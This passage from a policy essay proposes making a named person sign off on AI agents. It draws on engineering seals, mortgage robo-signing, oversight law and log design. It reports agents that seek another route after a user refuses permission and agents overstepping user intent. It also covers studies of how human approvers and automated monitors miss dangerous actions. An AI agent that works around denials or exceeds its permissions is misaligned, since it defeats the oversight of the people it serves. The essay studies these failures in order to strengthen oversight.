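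The record contained no evidence that anyone had calculated whether the connections could bear the load. Daniel Duncan, the project engineer at the structural engineering firm G.C.E. International, testified that he expected the fabricator to design them, but the fabricator understood from Duncan's drawings that he had already designed them. When a G.C.E. technician checking the fabricator's detailed shop drawings asked about the extra rods, Duncan answered that the change was "basically the same as the one rod concept". He did not review that connection, although the firm's procedures called for a detailed check. Jack Gillum, the firm's president, had sealed the structural drawings without reviewing the crucial one or making sure someone else had.

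The firm had another chance to find the mistake. After part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, the owner paid for a check of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to look personally at every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory. The walkways fell about a year after the hotel was finished.

The Missouri board filed its complaint in February 1984. After 27 days of hearings before a state commission, the board revoked the certificates of both engineers and of the firm. On appeal, Gillum argued that he could not lose a personal licence over Duncan's mistakes. The court held that the law gave the engineer who seals a project a "non-delegable duty", so Gillum remained responsible for the work he delegated. It also rejected the defence that engineers customarily left such connections to fabricators. The engineers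 could have been disciplined even without the collapse, because they had breached their duty by the time their design went into the building with their approval.

Gillum's seal did not prevent the collapse. The drafter of a rule on agents would call it a nominal approval, meaning a sign-off given without the time, information or authority to refuse, although Gillum had the authority and could have taken the time. The seal did let the board hold a person responsible when two companies each thought the other had done the calculation. An agent's deployer and the maker of its scaffold can likewise each think the other set the agent's spending limit. Missouri dealt with this by making the sealing engineer responsible for the whole project unless he disclaimed particular documents in writing. The Missouri Revised Statutes' *Personal seal, how used* still allows such disclaimers. A rule on agents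 could allow them too, if another named person accepts responsibility for the part disclaimed.

### How boards find and punish empty seals

Boards hear about misuse mostly through complaints. The Model Rules require engineers to report violations they know of. In 2026, an NCEES committee proposed limiting this duty to serious errors that may affect the public.

In NCEES's *Action Items and Conference Reports* (2026), the same committee describes a rise in complaints about fraudulent seals. Contractors on freelance websites such as Upwork, Fiverr and Freelancer offer engineering work and put a real engineer's name and seal on it without permission. People discover the fraud when the drawings never arrive, or when an official with a question contacts the engineer, who has never heard of the project. Many of the contractors work from abroad or another state, and most boards have no authority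 to take the websites to court. The committee advises boards to pass their findings to state attorneys general and to the Federal Trade Commission, which does not act on behalf of individual complainants.

The committee left the model rule on seals unchanged because nobody has yet settled what security measures to add. Lance Kinney, who chairs another NCEES committee, has suggested replacing the stamp with authentication like that used in online banking. A law on agents should require such authentication from the start, because if deployers can satisfy the sign-off rule by typing a name into a box, some will type the name of a stranger.

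One phone call to the engineer exposes a forged seal. Plan stamping is harder to detect because the engineer who stamped the plans will confirm the seal, so the board has to ask for the calculations, correspondence and drafts. North Carolina's decision to make the engineer prove responsible charge therefore matters more than the wording of the definition.

Boards punish engineers mainly through their licences. North Carolina's board can restrict an engineer's area of practice, order further education or require a new exam, according to NCDOT's *Ethics Program* (2026), a training course from the state's transport department. As a rough guide to the scale of penalties, PDH-Pro's *What are the Most Common Ethics Violations for Professional Engineers*, from a company that sells courses to engineers, lists a reprimand and a $500 fine for failing to show which engineer did which part of a job,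 and revocation and a $3,000 fine for sealing work that endangers the public. The larger fine is small beside the cost of most building projects, but revocation ends a career. A clerk who signs for an agent has no such licence to lose, so a rule that requires a signature but not a licence gives up most of the deterrent.

### What engineering bodies say about AI

Since 2024 engineering bodies have mostly answered questions about AI by restating the existing rule. The American Society of Civil Engineers adopted a policy in July 2024 that AI cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement (ASCE, 2024). The Texas Board of Professional Engineers and Land Surveyors declined to write a new opinion because it found its rules adequate, and told engineers not to use AI on projects outside their established competence. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note on AI* (2026) relies on the established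 principles of competence, accountability and verification. Newfoundland and Labrador's regulator, PEGNL, welcomes suitable AI tools in its *Practice Guideline for the Use of AI in Professional Work* (2026), provided engineers remain accountable.

NSPE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering Practice* applies the principle to the case of an experienced environmental engineer who used AI to draft a report and a set of design plans. The engineer checked the report thoroughly, comparing key facts with journal articles, but gave the plans only a cursory review. The client then found that the plans had misaligned dimensions and lacked safety features that local rules required. The society's ethics board decided that the report had remained under the engineer's direction and control, but that the engineer had failed to keep responsible charge of the plans. It also objected that the report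 lacked citations and that the engineer had uploaded the client's data without permission.

This is hard to reconcile with the society's position that review after preparation is not enough, since the engineer reviewed both documents after the AI had drafted them. The board responded by comparing the AI to an intern. The engineer should set the guidelines and constraints beforehand, then question and understand the result before accepting it. On that view, an engineer can direct a machine's work without watching each step.

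NCEES (2025) reported that its members had adopted a position statement on AI that calls for independent checks of AI output and clear records of methods, data and assumptions. The Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent the statement to its licensees in January 2026, noting that it was not law there. North Carolina's board goes further in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), where it expects the engineer to oversee all the input data and to be able to reproduce the output without any AI program. An engineer can do that for one beam calculation, but an agent will save little time if it has to wait for someone able to redo all its work.

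All these statements concern engineers who use AI to produce engineering documents. The NSPE would also apply the standards of professional engineering licensure to people who design, deploy or oversee AI systems that directly affect public safety.

### Whose name goes on the agent

If a legislature wanted a similar rule for the invoice agent, the named person should be the office manager, who sets the payment limit, and not the clerk, because responsible charge requires the power to change the work. The firm would also stay bound, as engineering firms are through their own certificates. The rule would add little for hobbyists, since the approver and the deployer are the same person.

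If several parties supply the agent, more than one may need to sign. The Texas Administrative Code requires engineers who share a job to note beside each seal which work it covers. A vendor could likewise sign for the scaffold's default settings, and the deployer could sign for the accounts and limits. One of them should also sign for the combination, given what happened between Duncan and the fabricator.

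### What the approver signs

The law must also specify whether the signature covers each action, a class of actions or the agent's configuration, meaning its model, tools, instructions, permissions and limits. The table applies each of the engineer's conditions to the two extremes, approval of each action and approval of the configuration.

| Engineer's condition | Signing each action | Signing the configuration |
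|---|---|---|
| Request comes directly to the engineer's firm | Fails if other agents or a timer start the work | Holds, because the firm decides to set up the agent |
| Supervision before the work is complete | Fails, because most steps take seconds | Holds if the approver helps to choose the tools and limits |
| Review of the final version | Holds for a few hundred actions a day at most | Holds for the settings, but not for what the agent does with them |
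| Power to change the work | Holds if the software delays the action | Holds for later actions, but cannot recall a payment |
| Competence in the field | Holds for familiar tasks such as payments | Requires knowledge of agents too |
| Records | Holds, because the scaffold can log each approval | Holds if every change creates a dated version |

The first problem with requiring a person to approve every action is the time it takes. A person who keeps reading each action before approving it, at one minute each, can approve 480 in an eight-hour day. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day would need 21 full-time approvers. The invented debt-collection firm, which has two people and 500 agents and sends 100,000 messages a day, would need more than 200.

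Signing the configuration takes far less time and has some support in engineering law. Under *Responsible Charge* in the Oregon Administrative Rules, one factor is whether the engineer established the method of work and the quality controls. But a drawing largely determines what the builder will build, while a configuration leaves the agent to decide much of what it does. An approver who signed the Melbourne agent's settings would not have known that it could cancel a stranger's gym booking.

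Under the Model Rules, a digital signature must become invalid if anybody changes any data in the signed document. Agents could use this rule more easily than engineers do. A scaffold could compare its current settings with the signed version each time it starts, and refuse to run unattended if somebody has added a tool, raised a limit or removed an approval step. The signature should also lapse if the developer replaces the underlying model. Deployers would complain about signing again every few weeks, but running a short set of test cases each time would be a reasonable burden for keeping the signature meaningful.

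Between these extremes, the approver can sign for a class of actions. In the Hyatt case, for example, fabricators' staff without engineering training could design simple connections by following a standard manual, although the project engineer stayed responsible. A simple connection became a special one, and needed an engineer's attention, when it carried a concentrated load or when its failure would bring down the whole structure.

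For the invoice agent, the simple class could be payments below €1,000 to existing suppliers whose bank details have not changed, up to a monthly total for each supplier. Larger payments, payments to a new account and payments that could not be reversed would fall outside it. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent makes 400 payments a month, and 50 large ones and ten small ones fall outside the class. If each approval takes three minutes, the manager spends three hours on those 60 and two more checking a sample of the rest, a total of five hours instead of the 20 needed to approve all 400. The drafter would therefore require a signature on every configuration, let the approver define classes within it, and reserve individual approval for severe or irreversible actions.

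Plan stamping, in which an engineer seals plans without properly reviewing them, would reappear as a service that signs agent configurations for a fee. A regulator can look for it by counting how many configurations each person signs. If a proper review takes 20 hours, a consultant who signed for 300 firms in one year would have needed 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work. The regulator should ask that consultant for records first.

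### Competence, blame and monopoly

Opponents of such a rule can object that nobody has agreed what a competent approver of agents should know, whereas engineers qualify through degrees, exams and years of supervised practice. Even the engineers' system does not work well for some newer fields. Elizabeth Beckett, president of NCEES, writes in its *Licensure Exchange* (2026) that areas such as cybersecurity do not always fit licences and exams. She suggests that a modern system might add portfolios of work, peer assessment and continuing checks. Florida's engineering board, FBPE (2025), describes cybersecurity as largely outside its licensing requirements.

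People who approve an agent's work often already have some of the competence they need. An accountant can recognise a suspicious invoice whether a person or an agent prepared the payment. But knowledge of the field was not enough in the NSPE case, where an engineer with several years' experience and strong technical skills missed the absence of safety features in plans from an unfamiliar tool. A law could therefore require approvers to know the work and to have tried the particular agent on, say, 200 past cases with known answers before signing. This requirement would not have to wait for an exam on agents in general.

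The objection about blame is more serious, because a firm could name a junior employee, give that person 400 requests a day and dismiss them when something goes wrong. The engineering model offers some protection, since Missouri punished the firm and its president as well as the project engineer. Responsible charge also need not decide who pays. Under *Section 6703* of the California Business and Professions Code, the phrase "does not refer to the concept of financial liability". The Model Rules also require engineers to notify their employer or client, and any appropriate authority, when somebody overrules their judgement and endangers the public.

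Someone who approves an agent's work should have the same duty, along with protection against dismissal for carrying it out. Even then, the approver would be in a weaker position than an engineer. If an engineer refuses to seal a bad design, every licensed replacement is bound by the same rule, but a firm can replace an unlicensed clerk with someone more willing to approve the work. Unless the approver holds a licence, the heavier penalty should fall on the firm.

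Licensing approvers would strengthen their position but could also create a monopoly. The model law funds licensing boards from fees and similar income, not the state's general fund, and the engineering societies that call licensed judgement irreplaceable represent people who sell it. Shortages are also a problem. Aimee McAuliffe, who runs the Professional Land Surveyors of Oregon, says in the NCEES newsletter that a lack of licensed surveyors stalls projects and increases political support for arguments against licensing.

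The law can avoid most of this by keeping the signature requirement separate from the licence requirement. Any deployer with the full set of duties would name an approver, who could show competence through an accounting qualification, relevant experience or a test on the agent. Only agents that could do severe and irreversible harm would need a licensed approver. The law could accept licences from several professions and from other states; Idaho has accepted out-of-state licences under its universal licensure law since 2020. A licensed engineer could be the approver for the agent that controls a town's water supply.

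## Telling a real approval from a nominal one

An approver with the right licence and experience can still approve an agent's work without reading it. This nominal approval leaves the same signature on record as a careful one. Approvers usually do this because they face too many requests, see too little information, have no real power to refuse, or are penalised for being slow. Banks and health insurers had all of these problems with human paperwork before anyone ran AI agents.

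### Too many requests

In 2010, American newspapers reported the testimony of Jeffrey Stephan, an employee of the lender GMAC Mortgage. He had signed as many as 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, swearing to personal knowledge of facts he had not checked. At that rate, if he worked 22 eight-hour days a month, he had about 63 seconds for each document. Other lenders had similar signers, and the practice became known as robo-signing. In February 2012, the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a $25 billion settlement with the federal government and 49 states over this and other abuses.

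Doctors at the insurer Cigna worked even faster. ProPublica reported in 2023 that they had denied more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared each patient's diagnosis with a list of accepted tests and procedures, and doctors signed the denials for mismatches in batches. Cigna replied that the system speeds up payment for routine care and that the review takes place after treatment. Many of the denials may have been correct, but a doctor cannot judge a claim in 1.2 seconds, so the signature added nothing to the software's result.

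People who supervise AI agents also approve nearly everything. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default before it ran a command. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so the rate alone does not prove carelessness.

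Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did coding work in a practice environment. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a plainly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when it appeared early in a session, but only about 5% did after 50 or more requests. An automated check, in which a second AI model reviews each command, blocked 89% of the same commands.

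The company used these results to justify making the automated check its default. The testers had no code of their own to lose, so people guarding their own systems may do better. Low stakes cannot explain the decline during a session, since the stakes did not change, but the testers who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

Many users turn approval requests off. According to Cosmic, a software company, a study Anthropic published in February 2026 found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users tend to watch the agent and interrupt it when necessary. That can be good supervision, but it isn't sign-off, so a law that requires sign-off would have to forbid this way of working or make an exception for it.

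### Too little information

An approver with plenty of time may still not know what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling users' files and found that the user's review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 the agent had run with automatic approval, and in 31 the request gave the user too little information. One request was to run a script called setup.py, which looked routine, but approving it allowed whatever code the script contained.

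*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the fact that matters is sometimes missing from the request. If a dishonest supplier splits a large bill into small ones, the approver will notice only if the screen also shows that supplier's total for the month. An approver who sees only the agent's own summary of an invoice is worse off, because they can check the agent's work only against the agent's own account of it.

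Better information helps approvers only if they know what to look for. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents that wrote code. They ran tests and inspected the results, but did not produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect, and some misread the evidence they had. They believed they had checked enough, and a log of their activity would have made them look conscientious.

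### No power to refuse, and a price for slowness

A refusal has to stop the agent from doing the thing refused. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, reports that agents are built to look for another route when a user denies them permission. An agent that is stopped from reading a password file may look for the password elsewhere. The study recommends that tools let users forbid a whole approach as well as a single action. If someone refuses a payment, the invoice agent should not be able to resubmit it the next day under a new reference number.

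Employers can also discourage reviewers from refusing. In 2024 ProPublica reported that Debby Day, a former Cigna doctor, said the company had tracked how fast she worked and threatened to fire her for being slow. Cigna said that it does not allow its doctors to rubber-stamp denials. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that programmers may also approve an agent's actions repeatedly because of fatigue and pressure to deliver, rather than because they trust the agent.

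A reviewer can be under pressure to approve without being threatened. Suppose a reviewer must clear 600 requests a day and write a ten-minute explanation for each refusal. One refusal then uses up the time for 12 approvals. The 2012 mortgage settlement addressed this kind of pressure by forbidding servicers to pay staff by volume in ways that encouraged haste over care.

### What the law counts as human oversight

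Legislatures often require human oversight without asking whether people can do it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 such policies. He concluded that people are mostly unable to perform the oversight these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable. He proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their planned oversight works before they use an algorithm. The wording of some newer policies comes closer to requiring this.

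Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Under EU regulators' guidelines, a company cannot avoid this restriction just by having an employee click to approve each decision. The human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this approach to Uber in 2023, after the company had removed drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the company had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

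Later that year the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. This can be true even when a bank clerk formally makes the final choice.

California's rules on automated decisions also depend on whether a human took part. Zweifel-Keegan explains that a system falls outside the rules if its human reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The GDPR works similarly, so under both laws a company gains by exaggerating what its reviewers do.

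Under Colorado's SB 26-189, as summarised by Holland & Knight (2026), people can request "meaningful human review" after an adverse decision. The reviewer must have authority to approve, modify or override the decision, consider the primary evidence and be trained for the task. They must also know the system's inputs, limitations and principal factors, and must not "default to the system output". Only this last condition directly targets rubber-stamping, but it describes a state of mind, which an inspector cannot see.

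The attorney general's rules, adopted on 19 November 2026, put the burden of proof on the employer. If a tool scores or ranks a person and the employer looks at the score before or while deciding, the rules presume that the score influenced the decision, which brings the tool under the act (quoted in Staney, 2026, *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*). The employer can rebut this by showing that whoever decided had the necessary time, authority and expertise and analysed substantial other information. In one of the rules' examples, a hiring manager who also read work samples and interviewed every candidate can probably rebut the presumption, but a manager who took the top name on the list without looking at anything else cannot. The rules were not yet final in early December, and a court order has suspended enforcement while a judge considers a challenge by the AI company xAI.

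Only the EU's AI Act creates a general duty to oversee a system while it runs. Article 14 requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign competent overseers and give them the necessary support. Gardhouse and colleagues think this approach suits agents poorly, because developers intend agents to work largely without people.

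| Law | Enough time | Enough information | Power to refuse | No penalty for slowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26(2) | Not mentioned, beyond "necessary support" | Yes, on the system's limits and output | Yes | Not mentioned |
| GDPR, Article 22, as courts and regulators read it | Not mentioned | Yes, all relevant data | Yes | Not mentioned |
| California's rules | Not mentioned | Yes, the output and other relevant information | Yes | Not mentioned |
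| Colorado's act and adopted rules | Yes, as evidence | Yes, including primary evidence | Yes | Not mentioned |

None of these laws would cover the invoice agent, but their wording is worth borrowing. A sign-off duty for agents could provide that an approval counts only if the deployer can show that the approver had reasonable time, saw evidence other than the agent's own account, and could refuse without losing pay or standing. The wording on refusal could come almost unchanged from the mortgage settlement. Putting the burden of proof on the deployer matters as much as the three conditions. North Carolina's board similarly asks an engineer to prove responsible charge.

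### What an inspector can measure

Deployers will rarely admit that their approvals are nominal, so an inspector has to work it out from records, which the law must require separately. The easiest thing to check is the average time per decision. A reviewer who approves 600 agent actions in an eight-hour day spends an average of at most 48 seconds on each, or 36 seconds if other work takes up two hours. In the invoice example, properly checking a payment against its purchase order takes three minutes, so checking 600 payments would take 30 hours.

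An average review time can make a careful reviewer look careless. Someone who spends ten minutes on each of the 40 riskiest payments has under nine seconds for each of the other 560, which may be a sensible way to divide the day. The inspector should therefore check what the fastest approvals were for. A two-second approval of a €9,000 payment to a new account is hard to defend. A long review time proves little, though, because the reviewer can leave the screen open while doing something else.

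To interpret the time spent on each request, the inspector needs to know how many requests the person receives from all the agents they supervise, and what other duties they have. At 48 seconds each, a reviewer reaches the fiftieth request after 40 minutes, and by that point the testers in Anthropic's experiment were catching almost nothing.

Refusal rates are easy to misread. An October draft of Colorado's rules presumed that a tool had influenced a decision when the reviewer saw its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that this penalised accuracy, because a trained reviewer might agree with the tool for independent reasons. The adopted text applies the presumption whether or not the reviewer and the tool agree, and treats decisions that departed from the output as one kind of evidence that the review was real.

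The objection holds for agents too. If one payment in 200 is wrong, a perfect reviewer refuses only 0.5% of them. A minimum refusal rate would lead reviewers to refuse good payments. The refusal rate becomes useful when the inspector knows how many errors there were.

An inspector can estimate a reviewer's catch rate by planting errors. Over a month, the scaffold mixes 20 false requests, such as invoices with altered bank details, into the 12,000 that a reviewer sees at 600 a day. A reviewer who normally catches 14% of such errors has about a 5% chance of missing all 20 (0.86^20). So if a reviewer does miss all 20, the inspector can be 95% confident that the catch rate is below about 14%. A reviewer who catches all 20 very probably has a catch rate above 86%. These figures assume that the errors are equally hard to spot and that the reviewer judges each one independently.

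If the reviewer approves a planted request, the scaffold must discard it. Anthropic's experiment worked this way, since it changed only the text that testers saw. Airports similarly insert images of imaginary weapons into the X-ray pictures that screeners examine. The deployer should not choose the errors, or it will choose obvious ones and tell the reviewer when to expect them. Reviewers will probably read more carefully if they know planted errors exist, which is a benefit as long as the testing continues.

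To find out what happens when a reviewer refuses, the inspector can take the reviewer's last ten refusals and check whether a manager overruled each one, whether the agent got the same result another way, and whether the refused item counted towards the reviewer's daily target. The inspector can also ask former employees, who have less to lose by answering.

Small firms are harder to test. A reviewer who misses all five planted errors may still have a catch rate as high as 45%, and five is already a lot for a firm with 400 payments a month. The scaffold's maker could plant a few errors with each of its customers and report the combined result, which would at least show whether its approval screen works. When people use agents at home, nobody sets targets or carries out inspections, so the quality of an approval depends largely on the scaffold's design.

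### Asking for fewer approvals

A law can also leave fewer approvals to inspect, for example by requiring approval only for large or irreversible actions. If that reduces 600 requests a day to 60, the reviewer has eight minutes for each. People also seem to think harder about bigger questions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of single commands but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents before it starts work. The rejections show that these users can say no, though plans may simply contain more to object to.

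*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that already work like this. The coding agent Devin asks its user to approve a plan and later the finished code. But an agent may come across something that nobody foresaw when the plan was approved, so the scaffold should still stop before any irreversible step that the plan did not mention.

A second option is for the deployer to set limits in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this on 113 people without software backgrounds. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group reviewed each action individually and blocked 59.6% of the seven overreaching actions. This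 is far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment, perhaps because there were few requests and their effects were described in plain words.

Another group began by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Their block rate was about 20 percentage points lower than that of the people who approved everything individually. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133. They felt as much in control as the other groups did.

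The groups were small, and Yan added people to the rule-setting group after the first random assignment. Even so, the results suggest that a duty to "set limits" will produce many rules that only postpone the decision. A drafter should ask for limits that settle the decision in advance, such as a monthly ceiling per supplier or a list of accounts the agent can never open. The limits should also not depend on a model to recognise the forbidden action. A bank can enforce a spending ceiling without one, for example. Yan tested a system that used a model to sort actions into categories, and it let through 14% of the tools that a "never" rule should have stopped.

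The third option is to review a sample afterwards. The mortgage settlement required servicers to check a statistically valid sample of their sworn documents at least every quarter. If 1% of an agent's payments are wrong, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong payment. Checking the sample takes 15 hours at three minutes per payment, whether the agent made 12,000 payments or 12 million. This saves large deployers a great deal of work, but the invoice firm, with 350 small payments a month, would have to check most of them to be equally sure. Because sampling finds errors only after the money has gone, it suits payments the firm can recover and faults that repeat.

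Anthropic's results suggest a fourth possibility, which is that software could do the approving. On the company's figures, a law requiring a human click for every command would have protected Claude Code's users less well than one accepting the automated check. But in an earlier test the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, usually because it mistook something the user had said for consent. Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A law could accept an automated check for actions that the deployer can undo and require the named human to approve the rest, provided that person's queue stays short enough for them to catch planted errors.

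## Requiring logs that show when an agent ran unattended

An inspector who suspects that human approval is only a formality needs a record of what the agent did and who, if anyone, was watching. Many scaffolds already keep logs, but mainly to help programmers find faults. Such a log may show that a payment went out at 14:02 but not whether a person approved it.

### What each entry must hold

An outsider can tell attended from unattended operation if every entry holds:

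- the time of the request, the decision and the action, to a fraction of a second;
- the action itself, in enough detail to identify whom it affected ("paid €212 to supplier 118");
- the tool and the account that the agent used;
- the permission in force, meaning whether the settings let the agent act alone or required approval;
- the approver's personal login, or "nobody";
- how long the request was open, and when the approver first looked at its details;
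- the versions of the model and the settings.

The permission in force is easy to leave out of a log. Without it, an entry with no approver could mean either that the settings allowed the payment without approval or that the scaffold wrongly skipped an approval. The version numbers connect each action to the configuration that a named person signed.

The scaffold should write the log, because the model's own account of its work may be wrong. It should also record when something expected fails to happen. *prEN 18229-1*, a draft logging standard from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), defines "event" to include an expected change that does not occur. For an agent, this could be a request that expired unanswered or a weekly check that nobody carried out.

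Recording that a person watched an agent is harder than recording that they approved its actions. A scaffold can log that someone had the agent's window open, but that person may have left the room. A rule could count a period as attended only if a person did something in the scaffold, such as answering a question or pausing the agent, at least every ten minutes.

### Forty approvals in two seconds

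The invented extract below comes from the invoice agent at a firm that tells its auditors a clerk approves every payment. The model is the same throughout, and the agent makes all the payments through the bank tool.

| Entry | Requested | Payment | Permission in force | Details opened | Decided | Approver | Settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,101 | 14:02:11 | €212, supplier 118 | Ask | Never | 17:58:03.1 | Clerk 2 | 14 |
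| 2,102 | 14:02:49 | €187, supplier 42 | Ask | Never | 17:58:03.1 | Clerk 2 | 14 |
| 2,103 to 2,139 | 14:03 to 15:46 | 37 payments under €1,000 | Ask | Never | 17:58:03.2 to 17:58:04.8 | Clerk 2 | 14 |
| 2,140 | 15:47:30 | €940, supplier 305 | Ask | Never | 17:58:04.9 | Clerk 2 | 14 |
| 2,141 | 15:51:02 | €9,200, supplier 77 | Ask | 17:58:20 | 18:02:41 | Clerk 2 | 14 |
| 2,142 | 18:05:10 | €310, supplier 118 | Allow under €1,000 | Never | 18:05:10 | Nobody | 15 |

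The first 40 approvals took 1.8 seconds in total, too fast for anyone to have clicked them one by one, so either the clerk pressed an "approve all" button or a script did the clicking. The clerk never opened the details of any of these payments, so they could have seen only what the list displayed. Checking them properly, at three minutes each, would have taken two hours. An inspector should treat all 40 as unattended, even though the log names an approver for each.

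A log that recorded only how long each request was open would have misled the inspector, because the first payment waited almost four hours in the queue.

Entry 2,141 counts in the clerk's favour because it shows that the clerk spent more than four minutes on the one large payment. The firm is at fault for telling its auditors that a clerk approved the small ones too. By entry 2,142, somebody has changed the settings to let small payments go out without a clerk's approval, so the settings at least show what happens. The inspector would next ask who made version 15 of the settings and whether the named approver signed it.

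### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring logs that show when an agent ran unattended. Article 12 (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The records must help identify risks and substantial modifications, and help the provider and deployer monitor the system. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, including this one, start in December 2027 at the earliest.

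The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which recognise people at a distance, for instance by their faces. These systems must log when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. A drafter could adapt that list for agents, but would have to add how long the verification took.

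Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep the logs, and Article 26(6) requires deployers to do the same. The minimum period for both is six months, which data protection law can override, and both duties cover logs only "to the extent such logs are under their control". If the invoice agent were high-risk and ran on its vendor's computers, the vendor would have to keep the log and the firm might have no copy. If a separate hosting company controlled the log, neither duty would clearly apply.

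The Act requires no log for the invoice agent, because the agent is not high-risk. The Act also excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions (Article 2(8), in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Anthropic found the break-ins in transcripts that it had kept for its own reasons.

Colorado requires deployers to keep records for six times as long, but the records can contain much less. Under the act that the Colorado General Assembly passed in May, a deployer must keep the records "reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance" for three years after each decision. These may include version numbers, lists of changes to the system and notes on steps to reduce risks. Such records would show which settings applied on the day an applicant was rejected, but not whether anyone had read the application. The attorney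 general's rules partly make up for this, because an employer that has to prove a real review took place has a reason to keep evidence of it.

### Technical standards

Neither the AI Act nor Colorado's act describes a log in enough detail for an engineer to build one. Two standards are meant to supply that detail for the AI Act. Smith (2026), in *Two standards, one architecture*, explains that the international one, ISO/IEC 24970, supplies the technical method, while the European one, EN 18229-1, connects it to the Act. Providers that follow the finished European standard can expect authorities to presume they comply. By June 2026 the international standard had reached its final draft and the European one had gone out for comment. CEN plans to publish both in mid-2027, about six months before the first logging duties begin.

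The drafts would help an inspector less than their titles suggest. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German electrical engineering association, explains that the international draft prescribes no fixed format, so two firms' logs may look different. The draft calls for user identities only where privacy permits, so a log could leave out the approver. It does treat human interventions as events to log.

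The European draft defines traceability as the ability to determine from the logs whether a system matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. An agent can meet that definition while running unattended. The Future Society, a think tank that Nannini and colleagues cite, concluded that the standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". A legislature that wants to regulate unattended operation should therefore list the required log fields in the law itself.

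The European draft has a better retention rule. If a hazard could cause irreversible harm, the log would have to be kept until somebody could identify the harm and attribute it. Six months is too short for the invoice agent if the accountant finds diverted payments only at the annual audit. A rule could require payment logs to be kept for 18 months, so that every entry is kept for at least one full audit.

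### Showing that nobody edited the log

The firm with the most to hide often holds the log, so it must be possible to detect any later changes. Programmers use a hash to do so, which is a short fingerprint that a standard formula calculates from any text. The same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different one.

Each entry stores the fingerprint of the entry before it, a code computed from that entry's contents. Suppose entry 2,101 has the fingerprint 7F3A (real ones are much longer), so entry 2,102 contains "7F3A". If the firm later changes the approver in entry 2,101, that entry's fingerprint becomes C91E, which no longer matches the one stored in entry 2,102. To hide this, the firm must also alter entry 2,102, which changes that entry's own fingerprint, so the firm must alter every later entry too.

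A computer can rewrite a whole chain in seconds, so the chain proves little if the firm holds the only copy. Someone outside the firm must hold at least the latest fingerprint. If the scaffold sends them one every hour, the firm can rewrite at most the last hour without being caught. Tallinn University of Technology's *Logging Policy* lists a public transparency file as one way to protect logs, along with hashing and read-only files.

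Even a perfect chain omits any action the scaffold never logged, for instance because someone had switched logging off or the agent paid with a card the scaffold did not control. It also cannot show that an entry was true when it was written. If three clerks share a login, the log can name the wrong person even though the fingerprints match.

Outside records can reveal missing entries. If the firm's bank statement lists 412 payments from the agent's account in March and the log lists 400, the inspector knows that 12 are missing. The scaffold can also write an entry every hour when the agent is idle, so that a gap stands out. If a regulator compared bank statements with logs at 50 firms and found unlogged payments at 10, it would need to find out how the agents had acted outside their logs, because stronger fingerprints would not help.

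### What electronic logs did to trucking

Nobody appears to have measured how compulsory logs affect the deployers of AI agents. The closest evidence comes from American trucking. Federal rules limit drivers' working hours, which many drivers used to record in paper logbooks. From 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation required nearly all semi-trucks to carry an electronic logging device, which records the hours automatically and is hard to manipulate. According to the University of Arkansas's *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the department had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

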